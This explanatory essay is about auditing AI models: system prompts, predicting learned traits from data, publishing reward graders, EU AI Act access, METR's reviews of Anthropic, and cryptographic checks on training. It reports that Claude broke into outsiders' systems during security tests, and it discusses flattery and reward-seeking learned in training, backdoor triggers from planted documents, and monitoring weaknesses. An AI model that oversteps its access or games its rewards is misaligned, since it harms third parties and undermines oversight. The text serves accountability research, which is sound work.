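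Instructions can change a model's behavior without any training. Developers often put a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see, before each conversation. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, before it had finished restoring the earlier model. In one of their wolf experiments, Nief and colleagues trained the student with a system prompt that described it as ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt that described it as Qwen. An auditor who tests a model with a different system prompt from the one users get could miss a behavior that users see often.

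A complete record of training would also leave out ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to another. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

### Predicting behavior before training

*From Data to Behavior* describes an attempt to detect hidden traits before a model learns them. The method requires the data and the model that the developer plans to train on it. It runs the model on the training examples, records its activations at the end of each one and averages them:

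h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

It then adds this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

new activation = old activation + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the signal. If the training examples contain a faint trace of pandas, adding their average should push the model toward pandas, as training would, but without changing the model's weights.

The researchers tried this on four datasets that looked harmless but were designed to create a preference. The results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, were mixed:

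| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the datasets, so even a rough warning is an improvement. But the method greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. Guessing that every preference would rise would have predicted direction equally well.

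The predictions also had an advantage that a real auditor would not have, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. The result depends heavily on α. In one test with four Reagan examples, the predicted preference was 15.6% with α at 1 and 17.6% with α at 2. It fell to zero with α at 3, because strong signals make the model write nonsense.

They also tried to predict how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on different kinds of ordinary data. Training on instructions that had nothing to do with safety raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%, but the method predicted 52.1%. For insecure code, the prediction of 44.85% was close to the actual 45.4%. But secure code raised the rate more, to 47.85%, so this result is weak evidence that the method can predict emergent misalignment.

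Every example in the datasets designed to create a preference came from the biased source, and the researchers did not test mixtures of biased and normal data. Detecting a preference from a mixture would probably be much harder, because if only one example in a thousand carried the signal, averaging would dilute it about a thousandfold. The method also doesn't identify which examples are responsible, and it can detect a preference for pandas only if someone thinks to ask about animals.

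The method's main advantage is speed. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on one GPU, while training the model and testing it directly took 2,519 seconds. That is still only 42 minutes, so for a dataset this small, an auditor with the data and the model would do better to train a copy and test it. A reliable shortcut would be much more useful for large training runs, but the method hasn't been tested on those.

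### What publishing rewards and graders would add

Publishing the rewards would have helped with both of OpenAI's documented failures. Outsiders with the graders and their weights could have scored pairs of frank and flattering answers to see which kind scored higher. They could also have added mentions of goblins to an answer to see whether its score went up. A written description would not have been enough, because when the grader is itself a model, outsiders need to be able to run it.

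Finding traits that spread indirectly takes more. An outsider would also need the prompts and the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With these, they could collect sample answers, score each one for both reward and flattery, and see whether the two scores rise together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar way to forecast how common a behavior will become:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

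L is the log-odds of the behavior, π is the share of answers that already show it, and g measures how much better those answers score than the alternatives. The constant κη depends on the training method. By this formula, if the reward advantage is the same, the log-odds of a behavior found in half of all answers rise about 25 times as fast as those of a behavior found in 1%. According to the report, combining π and g gave more accurate predictions than looking at the earlier model alone, but a published grader would reveal only g.

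All of this might still not expose reward-seeking, because the graders could be rewarding exactly the right behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, recommends checking saved versions of a model during training. Outsiders can't access those versions for most commercial models.

Olmo 3 is an exception. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports repeating the test on public versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, without finding the increase in reward-seeking seen in o3. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The researcher needed no permission from the developer, and published the code and every test result.

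## Access for approved auditors instead of publication

Explaining a model's behavior can require post-training examples, graders, reward weights and saved versions of the model, but commercial developers publish very little of this material. They could instead show it to approved auditors, who would report their findings without releasing it. Drug regulators worked this way for decades, and some AI companies have recently begun to accept a version of this approach.

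### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

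They give three reasons why querying a model is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so rare failures are easy to miss. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. And a model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

One of their examples is a model that panders to users' politics. If an auditor can only query the model, the only evidence they can gather that it doesn't pander is conversations in which it didn't. An auditor with access to the model's internal activations can also check whether they encode the user's politics. If a program can't tell from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to suit the user's politics.

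Casper and colleagues think training data and documentation help auditors design tests, spot likely problems and trace known problems to their source. For example, if everyone who wrote the example answers came from one narrow group, an auditor knows which biases to test for. An auditor can also search the data for planted documents and copyrighted works. Code and training settings save auditors time, because finding settings that work can take a developer weeks or months. With the company's own test results, an auditor can concentrate on what the company didn't test.

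The argument for seeing internal tests is stronger than the argument for seeing training data. Anyone who had read a full list of OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 could have noticed that none measured flattery. For training data, the paper relies partly on searches of LAION's image datasets, but those searches did not establish how the material they found had affected models.

One argument for giving auditors less access is that some questions don't require it. For instance, an auditor can test a hiring model for bias without its training data. Google argued more broadly in 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but the AuditBench results suggest that it is often right about detecting a behavior. Extra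 records can even distract an auditor, as they did Anthropic's auditing agents.

However, auditors can't always tell in advance which records they will need to answer a question. When Claude answered English questions in Russian, Anthropic's staff turned to the post-training examples only after using another tool that led them there. Limiting access to the records a question requires is sensible if auditors can request more as they learn more, and if someone other than the developer settles disputes over those requests.

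### What regulators and courts can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and any methods for detecting bias. Providers must also explain their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimize for, which comes much closer to describing the reward than anything in the public summary.

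Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request further information to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request technical access, including to the source code. The Act does not specify whether the Commission can demand the training corpus of a general-purpose model. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities full access to the training datasets when their work requires it. The Act is therefore clearest about data access for systems that auditors can often assess with queries alone.

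Some of what the AI Office collects could eventually reach the public. The EU access law behind the PTC Therapeutics ruling also applies to the Commission, so people can request its documents. But the law includes an exception that protects inspections, investigations and audits, so a request would probably fail while a case was open.

Copyright suits have given some outsiders direct access to closed training data. After The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) on which lawyers and experts for the Times and other newspapers could search the data. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the lawyers reported that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not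 the folder structure or file names, so the lawyers had to redo much of their work. The lawyers did not think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI denied losing evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. OpenAI ran the machines used to examine its own data, as GSK did with its remote desktop for Study 329.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What they may publish | Who pays |
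|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, general-purpose models | Officials and appointed experts see documentation and can test the model | Findings, without trade secrets | Mainly public funds |
| National authorities in the EU, high-risk systems | Officials see documentation and training datasets | Findings, without trade secrets | Mainly public funds |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI | Lawyers and their experts search training data | What the court allows into the public record | Each side, for its own lawyers and experts |

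Searching a corpus through a lawsuit is expensive. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on litigation over generative AI. Because the searches serve the lawsuit, the lawyers look for copied articles and have no reason to investigate other questions, such as why a model flatters people.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Developers will not be able to end these audits whenever they like, as they can with voluntary ones. Whether the audits can explain a model's behavior will depend on what the auditors see. An auditor who reads only a company's safety policies can check whether the company followed them, but will find out little about what its models learned in training. If developers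 choose and pay the auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, the state will also need rules on conflicts of interest.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public could not see. The reviews are about the models' risks, not their training data, but they are a good test of how private access works.

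In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR had only the internal version of the August 2026 report, which includes some passages omitted from the public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic claims in the report that the models' training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden, pervasive problem of this kind. The reviewers could judge Anthropic's reasoning for that claim but could not search the training data to test it.

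Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

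Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

For its next assessment, which asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR saw much more evidence but published a much smaller share of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check how METR interpreted it, which is where METR's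 judgment mattered most.

The assessment did correct the public record on one point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

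The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it says the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

An outside reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR agreed that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, because it thought the report's own was inadequate. In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found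 several new vulnerabilities.

Preparing files for an auditor can lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling records for METR found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is only one case, but the company found the gap in its search because an outsider was about to see the files.

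### Auditors who depend on the developer

In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without risking a veto. But Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

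These terms are much better than the contract Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers, which would have required them to keep even the contract's existence secret. An auditor who can disclose that a company made redactions, and whether the conclusions depend on them, can at least tell readers what they are taking on trust. The Tamiflu reviewers eventually went further and put the documents online, where another team used them nine years later. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic will be able to use the redacted evidence in this way.

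Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company with thousands. The post also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

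Judging by its published work, METR doesn't seem to favor the company it audits. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Even with the right to publish, an auditor that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften the report or choose safer questions, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. A law that guaranteed access would solve this problem.

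Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards. Working with several developers also makes an auditor less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies controlled which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

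### Release under a use agreement

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), the legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argue that the FDA already has the legal power to share much of the confidential trial data it holds, and that it should give researchers access under use agreements. These agreements would forbid commercial uses, such as relying on the data to win approval for a rival drug. Because competitors could not exploit the data, the company that submitted it would have a weaker claim that the government had taken its property.

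The proposal differs from existing data platforms, where companies pay the costs and help assess requests. It also differs from METR's arrangement because many teams could examine the same evidence and disagree in public. A similar scheme for AI could address much of xAI's complaint that California's law would let rivals learn which data to collect.

The scheme would be harder to run for AI, because regulators don't routinely hold training corpora. Enforcement would also be weaker, because an AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval, whereas the FDA can refuse a drug company's application if the company misuses a rival's trial data in it. The most valuable secret in a corpus may also be easy to remember, such as the proportion of code to web pages, so a researcher who later joins a competitor could pass it on without copying a file.

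Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies often hire each other's researchers. They suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, at nuclear sites. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. But an evaluator that works for several rivals holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target for spies.

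Copyright and privacy are stronger arguments against publishing a corpus than against supervised inspection. An auditor can search the data on the developer's computers without taking away a copy of the books in it, and only a few people bound by contract see the personal details. Supervised inspection also limits who has access to material the developer filtered out as dangerous, which an auditor would need to see to judge the filter.

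### Searching a corpus without copying it

An auditor may not need to read most of the corpus. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and a mock dataset. The auditor writes and tests a program on these, then submits it to run on the real ones. For example, such a program could check Claude's post-training examples for mismatched languages and return 50 suspect pairs for a person to read.

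The method suits auditors who know what to look for, but enough queries could reveal a lot of the text. Limiting how much each query returns would reduce that risk but make it harder to investigate unexpected results. The auditor also has to trust the developer to run the program on the real corpus and report the result honestly.

A developer can make cheating harder by committing to its corpus in advance. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every document. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains:

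parent = hash(left child, right child)

The developer publishes only this last hash, which reveals nothing useful about the documents. If the developer later changes even one character in one document, the hash will no longer match. To prove that a document was in the corpus, the developer supplies one neighboring hash for each round of pairing. The data behind the largest OLMo 2 model has 3.2 billion documents, and pairing them takes 32 rounds. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about one kilobyte.

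This proves that the corpus an auditor searches is the one the developer committed to, but not that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier can then repeat selected stretches of training and see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next. Another check takes less computation and relies on models' tendency to predict text better just after training on it. If a checkpoint does no better on the documents supposedly used just before it was saved, the record may be false.

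Repeating a random selection of stretches would catch large lies but not small ones. Suppose training consists of 10,000 stretches and the developer has lied about 1% of them. A verifier who repeats 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Repeating 300 stretches of training costs 3% as much as the original training. The model ten times the size of OLMo 2 would cost about $60 million to train, so checking it this way would cost about $1.8 million. But 250 planted documents, enough to install a hidden trigger in the largest models that Souly and colleagues tested, could all fit into one stretch, and the check would have only a 3% chance of including it. The verifier also can't demand an exact match, because two runs on identical data give slightly different models. A developer could therefore hide a small change within the margin allowed.

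A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had followed the stated training procedure on the data it had committed to, without showing that data to anyone. The system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. The largest OLMo 2 model has 3,200 times as many weights and took many thousands of steps to train, so for now anyone verifying the training of a large language model would have to see at least some of the data.
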